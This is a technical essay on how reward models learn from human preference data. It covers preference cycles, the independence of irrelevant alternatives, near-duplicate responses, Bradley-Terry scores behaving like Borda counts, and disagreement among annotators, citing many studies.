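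The cycles in this version come from treating a limited panel's votes as the whole population's. If the responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a panel of three labellers produces a cycle about 1.1% of the time, and a large enough panel almost never does. Adding people would not remove a cycle caused by lasting disagreement between groups, as in the Condorcet paradox. The theorem gives no estimate of how common such disagreement is.

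A cycle among poor responses also does little harm if another response beats them all. Without such a winner, a policy trained with a Nash method spreads its probability over several responses. Liu and colleagues prove that a winner also becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. With three labellers, its probability falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that number. But this result uses the same model of voters, so it also depends on the size of the panel. In a large population with softmax rankings, the strongest response beats every other.

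### Cycles in one person's choices

Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) reported the classic evidence that individuals can have cyclic preferences. In its first experiment, eight people chose repeatedly between pairs of specially constructed gambles, and some of their choices formed consistent and predictable cycles.

One explanation is that people compare options on the most important feature first but ignore small differences. Imagine an annotator who picks the more accurate response if the accuracy ratings differ by at least two points, and otherwise picks the clearer one:

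| Response | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

An annotator prefers response A to B and B to C because the first response in each pair is clearer, but prefers C to A because C is much more accurate. This cycle doesn't come from random error, so the annotator would repeat it if asked again.

Tversky's conclusion remained controversial. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explained that his statistical analysis did not allow participants to have different true orders of preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered his data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that there was no unambiguous evidence of cycles in individuals' preferences.

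Their alternative is that a person's ranking can change from one occasion to the next but is consistent on each occasion. Someone who alternates equally between the three rankings in the Condorcet paradox will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. The person's most frequent choices form a cycle, although they never hold a cyclic preference. Researchers can test this explanation with an inequality:

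P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This inequality is the earlier 200% limit in another form. According to *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, which uses the test, a mixture of consistent rankings can explain a person's choices among up to five options exactly when every trio satisfies the inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues found that data from many studies designed to provoke cycles were consistent with such mixtures.

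There is better evidence that people's most frequent choices can cycle. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals predictably violated weak transitivity. But Birnbaum (2010) found in four new studies that very few people showed the cycles predicted by the priority heuristic, a rule similar to the one in the table. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) combines Tversky's eight subjects with 18 from a replication and classifies 9 of the 26 as maximally rational by its measure.

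Cyclic choice probabilities are equally hard for a scalar reward model to fit whether a person has a cyclic preference or merely changes their mind. But these experiments provide little evidence about how often people's choices between chatbot responses are cyclic, because the researchers chose gambles that were likely to produce cycles.

### Mixtures of rankings in AI models

A mixture of consistent rankings can also explain much of the inconsistency in AI models' choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair in four sets of 50 items, varying the wording and showing each pair in both orders. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life.

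Simulations showed that, in nearly every case, the choices departed too far from strong transitivity to be explained by a single ranking with random error, even when the wording and order stayed the same. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

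Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on new pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. This supports the mixture explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that correlated errors could look like several rankings.

The rankings do not always represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among US cities by population in two components of its mixture, which together made up 41% of the weight, and 41st in the largest component. Denver is 19th. In this case, the mixture describes inconsistent factual knowledge, so averaging the answers or finding the correct one would make more sense than preserving both rankings.

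The same method split human answers to the car dilemmas into three components. Answers in the largest, with 59% of the weight, tended to save children and pregnant women. Answers in another, with 26%, tended to save doctors and executives at the expense of those groups. Lasting disagreements like this could produce majority cycles, but finding several rankings in a population does not show that its majorities cycle.

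### Evidence from judgements of responses

Very little published research reports how often human preferences between chatbot responses form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but reports cycle rates only for AI judges. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of the cases tested, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. Each case tested had two verdicts that formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so a judge that chose at random would violate transitivity half the time.

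Counting cycles in the human labels would not reveal much, because most of the labels come from SHP-2, a dataset of comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange. SHP-2 treats one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. Labels that follow a single list of scores cannot form cycles, even if the voters' own preferences do.

Even in data with direct comparisons, a raw count of cycles can be misleading. Suppose that people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and each pair gets one label. The three labels form a cycle 12.7% of the time by chance. If the responses are equally good, the figure is 25%. Researchers need repeated labels to distinguish these chance cycles from real ones.

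Yang and colleagues removed 22% of human preferences between video answers to eliminate cycles, but this figure doesn't measure how common cycles are, since one mistaken label can put several correct ones into a cycle. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) calls human preferences "often intransitive" but gives no rate. Its developers use Bradley-Terry as an approximation and correct or down-weight labels that form cycles contradicting a trusted reward model. This may improve the training data, but it also removes evidence of any real cycles. Zhang and colleagues selected the cycles in their constructed datasets, so those datasets can't show how common cycles are either.

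The most informative test on human votes is Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena, where the votes are used to compare whole language models instead of individual responses. Xing excluded ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds, weighted by the number of votes. In simulations where a Bradley-Terry model generated the votes, chance alone produced an average cyclic share of 2.5% and rarely produced one as high as 4.2% (p = 0.008).

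The votes therefore did not fit Bradley-Terry exactly, but the misfit was tiny. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that the best scalar scores lost about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit for a two-way vote. The evidence of a misfit was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The votes came from many people using different prompts, which could have created the cyclic part even if each person's preferences between responses were transitive. The 4.2% is not an estimate of how often majorities cycle, because a cyclic part can exist without any majority cycle.

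A more direct study would ask the same people to compare each pair of three responses to one prompt several times. Researchers could then distinguish cycles in one person's preferences from random errors and from disagreement between people. There is good reason to think that cycles are possible, but there will be no reliable estimate of how common they are until someone collects such data on a large scale.

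## Does the choice between two responses depend on what else is on offer?

Cycles can appear even if people only see two responses at a time. The softmax also predicts that adding a third response never changes the odds between the first two. Choice theorists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

### Two conditions with the same name

In Luce's sense, IIA is a condition on choice probabilities. For any two responses A and B, and any two sets S and T that contain both,

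P(A from S) / P(B from S) = P(A from T) / P(B from T)

Under the softmax, the ratio of two responses' probabilities never depends on the other responses on offer. The softmax divides every exponentiated score by the same total, and the total cancels when one probability is divided by the other.

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the same name to a condition on group rankings, which he used in his impossibility theorem of 1951. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains, Arrow's condition compares two situations in which the options are the same but people's rankings differ. If everyone ranks A against C the same way in both situations, the group must also rank A against C the same way in both, whatever people think of B. For example:

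| Person | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Second | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| Third | C, A, B | B, C, A |

The first person prefers A to C in both situations, and the other two prefer C to A. A majority vote therefore puts C above A both times, which satisfies Arrow's condition. A Borda count that gives two points for first place and one for second violates it. The count produces a three-way tie in the first situation but gives C three points and A two in the second, even though the only relevant change is where people placed B.

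A scalar reward model's predictions satisfy Luce's condition by construction, but the model can still break Arrow's. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that ordinary reward models combine conflicting judgements by Borda count, so a model's learned ranking of A and C can depend on what annotators think of B.

### Near-duplicates

The standard objection to Luce's condition involves options that are almost the same. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three messages, "dog", "cat" and "feline", that each guess a person's favourite pet. Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the only choices are "dog" and "cat", each gets half the votes, so a softmax gives them equal scores. "Feline" means the same as "cat", so it gets the same score, and the softmax predicts that each message will get a third of the votes. But dog lovers would still choose "dog",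 and cat lovers would split between the other two, so the shares would be a half, a quarter and a quarter.

According to *Debreu's choice model*, Gérard Debreu criticised Luce's theory in 1960 with what became known as the red-bus, blue-bus example. Commuters choose between a car and a blue bus, and then a red bus is added that differs from the blue one only in colour. The red bus should take half of the blue bus's passengers and none of the car's.

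The softmax gets this wrong because it assumes that the random errors in people's perceptions of different options are independent. In the race between alarm clocks, "cat" and "feline" each have their own clock, so adding a second cat message gives cats a second chance to win. But anyone who likes "cat" also likes "feline", so the two messages should share one clock. Economists and psychologists have built choice models that work roughly this way. *On the equivalence between elimination-by-aspects and generalised extreme value models* describes two families of them, both of which group similar options in a tree and so relax IIA.

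In the pet example, the odds of "dog" against "cat" rise from 1:1 to 2:1, even though each person likes dogs and cats exactly as much as before. The odds change because the example pools people who disagree, as the coffee example does with iced-coffee and hot-coffee drinkers.

A third option can also change one person's choice. In the decoy effect, if a shop sells a $3 small soda and a $5.10 large, adding a $5 medium makes the large look like a bargain, so some people who would have bought the small buy the large. Scalar scores cannot represent either pattern, but a developer might want to respond to them differently. In the pet example, the developer needs a better way to infer stable preferences from choices, whereas in the decoy effect the preferences themselves are not stable.

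### Fitting scores to choices from larger sets

Near-duplicates can make a reward model favour the less popular kind of response. In a thought experiment by Xu and colleagues, 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, and people are indifferent between responses of the same kind. Suppose the two kinds are formal and casual, and annotators choose from a set of two formal responses and one casual one. The 60% who want a formal response split evenly, so each formal response gets a share of 0.3 and the casual one gets 0.4. A softmax can match these shares only if

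r(casual) − r(formal) = ln(0.4 / 0.3) = ln(4/3) = 0.29

If annotators had instead chosen between one formal and one casual response, the shares would have been 0.6 and 0.4:

r(casual) − r(formal) = ln(0.4 / 0.6) = ln(2/3) = −0.41

The same people with the same opinions thus produce opposite rankings, depending on how many responses they see.

Xu and colleagues work out when this reversal happens if a language model generates the choice sets. If both kinds of response had equal scores, the softmax would predict that formal responses win as often as they appear. When they win less often than that, training lowers their score. Formal responses therefore come out ahead only if the share of people who prefer them is larger than their average share of the places in sets that contain both kinds. If the language model writes a formal response with probability q, and each set has K responses, that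 average share is

(q − q^K) / (1 − q^K − (1 − q)^K)

For pairs, the threshold is always one half, so the majority's favourite wins. But if the model writes formal responses 80% of the time and annotators choose from sets of four, the threshold for formal responses is 66%, so they lose even if 60% of annotators prefer them. A language model that already writes mostly what people want makes this error more likely, because it fills the sets with near-duplicates of the popular kind.

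In simulations with these percentages, policies trained on pairs consistently wrote the popular kind of response, while policies trained on larger sets consistently wrote the unpopular kind. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference data without a separate reward model, failed in the same way because its loss uses the same softmax.

The simulations exaggerate how far a policy would move in practice. Xu and colleagues multiply the reward by the number of preference records, so the KL penalty becomes negligible as the dataset grows. With the usual objective and a β of 1, a score gap of 0.29 in favour of casual responses would reduce the share of formal responses only from 80% to 75%. The gap learned from pairs would raise that share from 80% to 86%. Training on the larger sets would still push the policy in the wrong direction.

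#### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues also tested the problem with real language models, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer, and GPT-4 a more informative one. One training set had 800 queries, each with one response from each model. In the other, each query had one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. It picked a GPT-4 response in about 70% of queries, whether the set had two responses or four.

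The researchers trained a reward model based on a small version of PaLM 2 on each dataset, then tested both models on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs picked the preferred response about 70% of the time, which is roughly the best possible when annotators split 70 to 30. The model trained on sets of four was right less than 50% of the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's responses higher. This happened because GPT-3.5's single response in each set won 30% of the time, while GPT-4's three responses split the other 70%, or about 23% each.

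The experiment shows convincingly that the ordinary softmax loss can fail on choices from larger sets. It is weaker evidence about people, because the annotator was a language model whose instructions made it choose mainly on one distinction. The sets were also deliberately unbalanced, and the published results cover only one prompt, although Xu and colleagues say that other prompts gave similar results.

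#### How much this matters for ordinary preference data

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw is not pronounced in the most common approach, which fits a reward model to pairs of responses and then trains a policy to maximise the reward. Their warning is mainly for developers who want to collect or use preference data differently, for example by having an image generator show four pictures and record which one the user chooses.

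They suggest converting a choice from a larger set into several pairs, but caution that this may have its own flaws. The simplest conversion, which counts the chosen response as beating each of the others, doesn't help at all in their thought experiment. In 100 choices from two formal responses and one casual one, the casual response is chosen 40 times and beats both formal responses each time, which gives it 80 wins. A formal response is chosen 60 times and beats the casual one each time, which gives 60 wins. The casual response therefore wins 57% of its pairs against formal responses, and the fitted gap is again ln(4/3).

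Full rankings avoid the error in this example. People who prefer formal responses would rank both of them above the casual one, so each formal response would win 60% of its comparisons with the casual one. InstructGPT's method of collecting rankings and splitting them into pairs is safer here than recording only the top choice. Even the Plackett-Luce loss, which assumes IIA at every step, gives the formal responses higher scores if annotators rank all three.

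Comparing responses in pairs does not protect every training method from the effect of other possible responses, however. Inclusive learning trains a policy so that its probabilities follow Luce's rule, with the aim of writing each kind of response as often as people prefer it. If 60% of people prefer formal responses, each formal response becomes 1.5 times as likely as each casual one. With ten possible responses of each kind, the policy writes formal ones 60% of the time, as intended. With ten formal and 100 casual responses, it writes formal ones only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word a long answer than a short one. This effect is another reason not to treat Dumoulin and colleagues' p* as a description of what a language model ought to write.

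### Near-duplicates in pairwise data

An ordinary reward model trained only on pairwise comparisons can also be sensitive to near-duplicate responses. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that adding a near-copy of one response can substantially change the scores a Bradley-Terry model learns. The theorem covers the standard maximum-likelihood fit with a small penalty on large scores, and it holds even with enough data to know exactly how often each response is preferred to each of the others.

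The cause is again the Borda count. When every pair appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average win rates, which depend on the opponents. Suppose 70% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 30% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 70% of the time, so its average win rate is 70%. B beats A 30% of the time and C every time, for an average of 65%, so A ranks first. Now add a copy of C. A's average stays at 70%, but B always beats the copy, so its average rises to 77%. B now ranks first, although 70% of people still prefer A to B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found a similar reversal in a simulation when a third option joined two others, while a voting method called a maximal lottery gave a stable result.

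This problem has a different cause from the one in Xu and colleagues' example, where the model misinterprets choices from large sets. Here, the model treats each pair correctly, but its scores cannot fit all the pairs, so the mix of pairs in the data determines which errors it makes. If the pooled preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the true scores would fit every pair, and extra copies would matter only through the penalty on large scores.

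Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others in the dataset. They represent each response as a point in space and weight it by the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. For responses at three corners of a square, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a fourth response is added very close to one of the outer two, the combined weight of those two close responses is 0.42, only slightly more than the 0.375 that the original had alone, and the other weights barely change. In the example with A, B and C, sharing C's weight between its two copies would restore the original ranking.

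Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to near-duplicates if no annotator's opinion changes sharply between neighbouring points. That is a strong assumption for text, because two answers that differ only by the word "not" might be close together in an embedding. The method would then treat them as nearly redundant.

Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated three types of annotator who valued food, art and romance differently. The standard reward model scored romance highest on the original data and art highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted model's average scores for the three topics stayed about the same. The researchers don't claim that near-duplicates are common in practice, and they note that real answers to this prompt might not divide so neatly by topic.

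### When a judge needs to see the other candidates

On some tasks, independent scores fail even with better weighting. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* with the task of picking the median number. The right choice from {2, 5, 8} is 5, and the right choice from {2, 5, 1} is 2. A model that scores each number separately cannot get both sets right, because 5 must score higher than 2 in the first set and lower in the second, but each number's score stays the same.

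To see how much this matters in practice, Li and colleagues trained models to choose among actions for an AI agent, such as which tool to use or which element of a web page to click. All of them started from the same 2-billion-parameter model. Some scored each candidate separately, and others were setwise, reading every candidate in one prompt. Neither approach won throughout. The table gives the accuracy of the best model of each kind on some of the tasks:

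| Task | Setwise | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a function | 93.4% | 91.1% |
| Decide whether the available functions can handle a request | 75.9% | 60.9% |
| Choose among up to 16 web-page elements | 26.3% | 23.2% |
| Choose among up to 64 web-page elements | 15.3% | 16.4% |
| Choose an action (Open-Jev) | 41.6% | 62.6% |
| Give a rating on an ordered scale (Open-Jev) | 56.9% | 62.3% |

The largest gaps seem to have little to do with comparing candidates. In the second task, only 16.5% of the correct answers were "yes". The setwise model answered "yes" 26% of the time, and one of the separate scorers 52% of the time. Much of the gap on Open-Jev actions came from a platform game where the same seven moves were offered at every step and the same one was nearly always correct. The separate scorers picked that move 89.5% of the time. The fine-tuned setwise models never picked it, apparently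 because the main one had learned to favour certain answer letters rather than certain moves.

Li and colleagues therefore built two tasks that require comparing candidates. In one, the model must pick the tool with the median fee, and in the other, the tool whose function no other tool shares. The examples come in pairs, and replacing one candidate in the first example with a different one in the second reverses the correct choice between two others. A model passes a pair only if it gets both examples right. As the proof implies, models that scored candidates separately passed 0% of the pairs.

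Although the setwise model saw every candidate, it passed only 3% of the pairs after ordinary training. When the researchers replaced 10% of its training data with examples of these tasks, it passed 99% of new pairs like those in training and 83% of pairs with unfamiliar fee ranges, functions and wording.

They also tested a design that needs less computation. It processes each candidate separately, then compares the results with a small attention layer. It passed none of the pairs after the same training. When half of its training data was devoted to these tasks, it passed an average of 9% of the familiar pairs and none of the unfamiliar ones. A lower learning rate raised one run to 79% on familiar pairs, but only 3% on unfamiliar ones. On the ordinary benchmarks, this design performed about as well as separate scoring. The study covers only one small base model, so larger models might learn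 to compare candidates with less help.

*LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) reports a clearer advantage for joint scoring. Its method lists every option in one prompt and reads off the probability that a language model gives to each option's number. With a 4-billion-parameter model and no extra training, the method correctly answered 81.4% of the 231 public questions in JevBench, which tests choices among fixed options, yes-or-no decisions and ratings. Another system that used the same model but asked about each option separately scored 76.2%, or about 12 fewer correct answers.

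Li and Wagle attribute the gap between the two systems to questions that require comparison, such as finding the closest match or recognising that the answer is "none of the above". But the systems also differ in their prompts and how they turn the model's output into scores. After training both kinds of model, Li and colleagues found almost no gap on 155 JevBench questions. The best setwise model scored 73.5% and the best separate scorer 74.2%.

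### Questions about the set and questions about quality

The median argument applies only when changing one candidate should reverse the order of two others. Many questions that sound comparative aren't like this. For example, a model can find the closest match by scoring each option's closeness separately and choosing the highest. It can handle "none of the above" by giving that option a fixed score, higher than any wrong answer's and lower than any right answer's. Joint scoring may make these questions easier, but they don't require it.

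The same is true of most judgements of quality. If A is a more accurate and helpful answer than B, it remains so when C is added. But seeing C may help a judge estimate the quality of A and B. For example, if A and B give the same wrong answer to a calculation and C gives a different one, the disagreement is a reason to check the working, which may change the judge's estimates. This supports the accuracy argument for joint models.

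The other responses on offer matter more when a user will receive several at once, because a second copy of a good answer adds little.

A decoy effect in human labels would be harder to deal with. A setwise model could learn to predict the effect, and the reward for A would then depend partly on which poor responses the policy happened to sample alongside A. The model would predict annotators' choices better, but it would probably be worse at identifying which answer a user should get. Xu et al. and Procaccia et al. used language models as annotators, so their experiments cannot show how often people reverse a preference between two chatbot responses after seeing a third.

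## What a single score measures when people disagree

A Bradley-Terry model gives every response a score even when no set of scores fits people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, these scores rank responses by Borda count, which is their average win rate.

Suppose that 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The responses then win this often:

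| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, and the majority preferences form no cycle. B still has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C, so the model ranks B first. The best-fitting scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

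### Why the scores follow average win rates

During training, a response's score rises if it wins more often than the model predicts and falls if it wins less often. The scores settle when the two averages match for every response y:

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over opponents z = average of P(y over z) over opponents z

If we count a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, every response has the same list of opponents. The left side then depends only on r(y) and rises with it, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this matching condition back to Zermelo.

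The model's predictions only have to match each response's average win rate. In the example, the model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, A beats C 78% of the time and B beats C 82% of the time. The resulting averages are correct, at 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, but each prediction is off by about 18 percentage points, and the first has the wrong winner.

The theorem also assumes that training can give each response any score, whereas a real reward model must compute scores from text. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result by Ge and colleagues for models whose score is a weighted sum of a response's features. Such a model can rank one response below another even though everyone prefers the first. Borda count never does this, so a restricted reward model can behave worse than the voting rule it approximates.

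### Average wins and average ratings

A model trained on people's ratings to minimise squared error learns each response's average rating. In a Borda count, each person instead gives a response a score equal to the share of the other responses they rank below it. B gets 0.5 from each of A's supporters, who rank it above C only, and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 0.7. How much better someone finds B than C does not affect this score.

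Suppose the 60% would rate A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the 40% would rate them at 0, 2 and 1. The average ratings are 6, 1.4 and 0.4. Both the averages and the majority votes rank A first, B second and C third, but a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons still ranks B first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more practical example, a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers come from richer families and lose 1 point because the information is a small nuisance, while the other 20% gain 10 points from it. Including the information raises the average by 1.2 points, but answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

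*The Sign Estimator* similarly criticizes the standard method for giving weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging ratings also assumes that a 10 from one person means the same as a 10 from another.

The two methods rank responses in the same order if hidden context acts as random noise that is independent and equally spread for every response. This assumption is reasonable for careless mistakes, but it doesn't fit the Pell Grant example, where opinions vary far more about one answer than about the alternatives.

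### Scores that depend on which responses people see

Leaving out a response can change the ranking just as adding a near-duplicate can. If annotators in the first example never see C, they only compare A with B, and A comes first by 0.41 points even though no annotator has changed their mind.

Developers usually get both responses in a pair from a language model. In Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem, each opponent counts in proportion to how often the model produces it. B beats C 40 percentage points more often than A does. A does 10 points better than B against either A or B, counting ties as half a win. B therefore comes first if C makes up more than 20% of the responses, and A comes first if C makes up less.

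Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this sensitivity is general. Whenever the best Bradley-Terry fit gets some pair wrong, some other way of sampling the same responses gives different score gaps. The proof starts from a pair that the model gets wrong, such as A and B, and makes B appear more often. The error on that pair then counts for more in A's average, so the old scores no longer match the average win rates and training has to change them.

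The effect matters most when developers alternate between collecting comparisons and training the policy. Suppose the policy starts by writing A, B and C equally often. Training on the scores above with a β of 1 changes the probabilities to 38% for A, 51% for B and 11% for C. C is now below the 20% threshold, so a reward model trained on new comparisons would rank A first instead of B.

Munos and colleagues argue that a developer can keep a model that takes two responses together as input and add new data in each round, because the probability that people prefer A to B does not depend on how often either appears. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data the model will still be less accurate on pairs it has rarely seen.

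#### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Annotators may compare some pairs far more often than others, and the Bradley-Terry ranking may then differ from the Borda ranking, as *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe what the model learns in this more general case. Training still finds the Bradley-Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest to people's, as measured by average KL divergence, but the average now weights each pair by how often annotators compare it.

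A model that fits those pairs closely can still be wrong about others. Suppose annotators compare A with B and A with C, but never B with C. Scores of 0.41 for A and 0 for both B and C fit the data perfectly. The model then treats B and C as equally good, although everyone prefers B to C.

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees a perfect fit. If the winning response always comes from one source and the losing response, independently, from another, Bradley-Terry scores can match the preferences in the data exactly. The score is

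r(y) = log (probability that the winning source produces y / probability that the losing source produces y)

A developer can create preference data that a single score fits perfectly by having a strong language model write every chosen response and a weak one write every rejected response. A response that the strong model writes three times as often as the weak one gets a score of log 3, or 1.10. The perfect fit doesn't show whether people agree, because the score measures only which of the two models is more likely to have written the response.

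### In defence of Borda count

Training one policy for people who disagree requires some way of weighing their opinions, and Borda count is a well-established one. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours broadly accepted responses over those backed by a narrow majority. In the first example, 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so a developer who wants to avoid annoying a large minority might well choose B. Borda count also produces a ranking when majority preferences form a cycle.

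The usual criticism is that this favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Many developers change the rule by taking a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues show that this leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first. The winner changes here because the majority vote discards the size of each majority.

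*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) limits how badly Borda count can do. It assumes that people value each option between 0 and 1 and that their rankings follow a softmax over k times those values, so a larger k means more consistent choices. The best option's average value is then at most this many times that of Borda's winner:

k × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

The bound also holds when some pairs appear more often than others. When k is 1, people prefer an option worth 1 to one worth 0 about 73% of the time, and the bound is 2.2. When k is 5, they do so 99% of the time, and the bound rises to 5.1. The guarantee is weak for people with firm opinions, like the families in the Pell Grant example, because a person who always picks the same option reveals little about how much they value it.

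The defence works best when a developer has deliberately chosen both Borda count and the set of responses to compare. It is harder to defend a ranking that depends on whatever responses a language model happened to write.

### An incentive to misreport

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can sometimes get a result they prefer by giving false answers, a well-known weakness of Borda count. In the first example, A loses to B if everyone answers honestly. If all of A's supporters say they prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls from 70% to 40% and C's rises from 20% to 50%. A's stays at 60%, so A wins. A also wins if only some of its supporters lie this way, as long as they make up more than a third.

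Replacing Borda count would not remove the problem entirely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any rule for picking one winner from three or more options can reward a false ranking, unless it involves chance, excludes some options in advance or always picks the same person's favourite. Paid annotators usually have little stake in the result and don't know which comparisons will matter. The incentive to give a false ranking is stronger on public sites, where organised groups may care how a chatbot discusses their cause.

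### What pairwise choices leave out about annotators

Developers can't always avoid these compromises by finding the different groups of annotators and training a model for each. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that the groups can be impossible to identify from one pairwise choice per person, even with unlimited people. They assume that a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features and that the weights may differ between people. If half of people have one set of weights and the other half have exactly opposite weights, every comparison splits evenly, just as it would if nobody cared about any of the features.

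Asking people to pick from three responses can distinguish disagreement from indifference when pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose half of people score a long answer 2, a medium one 1 and a short one 0, and the other half score them 0, 1 and 2. Each pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when people see all three answers, 38% choose the long one, 24% the medium one and 38% the short one, whereas indifferent people would choose each a third of the time.

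Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of weights. Each person needs to make only one choice and doesn't have to rank the rejected options. The theorem requires that the features vary enough and that the responses people see do not depend on their preferences. It also assumes that each person chooses by a softmax. If people avoid the medium answer for some other reason, such as a decoy effect, the method could mistake one group for two.

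Pairwise choices can still reveal groups in some populations, such as the iced-coffee and hot-coffee drinkers. The impossibility result only means that no method works for every population. Many comparisons from the same person also identify that person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their idea on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice between phrases describing behaviour, and the researchers trained a mixture of language models that inferred the groups. For the two opposite personalities, the best model in the mixture predicted choices with 52% and 55% accuracy after training on pairs, and 58% for both after training on sets of three. The third option helped, but the method was still far from recovering the groups, since accuracy was 76% and 77% when the true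 groups were known.

#### Asking the same person again

An even split on a single pair of responses can come from lasting disagreement or from random choices. One label per person is not enough to distinguish the two. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that nobody has a preference but the form requires a choice.

Their first remedy is to ask some annotators the same question twice. In all of these cases, two different people disagree half the time. One person's two answers also differ half the time if they are random, but never if the person has a fixed preference. In general, lasting disagreement between people equals twice the gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person's answers differ. A value of 0 means no lasting disagreement, and 1 means an even split between fixed opinions. Annotators who remember and repeat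 their first answer would make disagreement look more lasting than it is.

The second remedy is to let annotators abstain, which shows how many have no clear preference. A developer needs both remedies to decide whether to average out random errors, personalise the model or ask for more information. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, where each remedy on its own left two of the three situations indistinguishable.

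*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly argues that a single policy should be trained to maximise the average reward across user types, and that this requires information about the annotators. Even a little information helps, and feedback from every user type on the same comparison makes it possible to learn the best policy.

### Reward models where annotators disagree

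In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements, enough to test reward models on contested responses. The responses answered 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Twenty-five annotators rated each of 750 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 compared each of 500 pairs. They often disagreed about which response was better.

The researchers compared these judgements with the scores of six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. The scores correlated substantially less with people's average ratings on the responses that divided annotators most, and the same was true of the pairwise comparisons. The correlation was also lower among responses of similar average quality. Language models prompted as judges showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that reward models do worse in these cases because they learn mostly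 from examples on which annotators agree.

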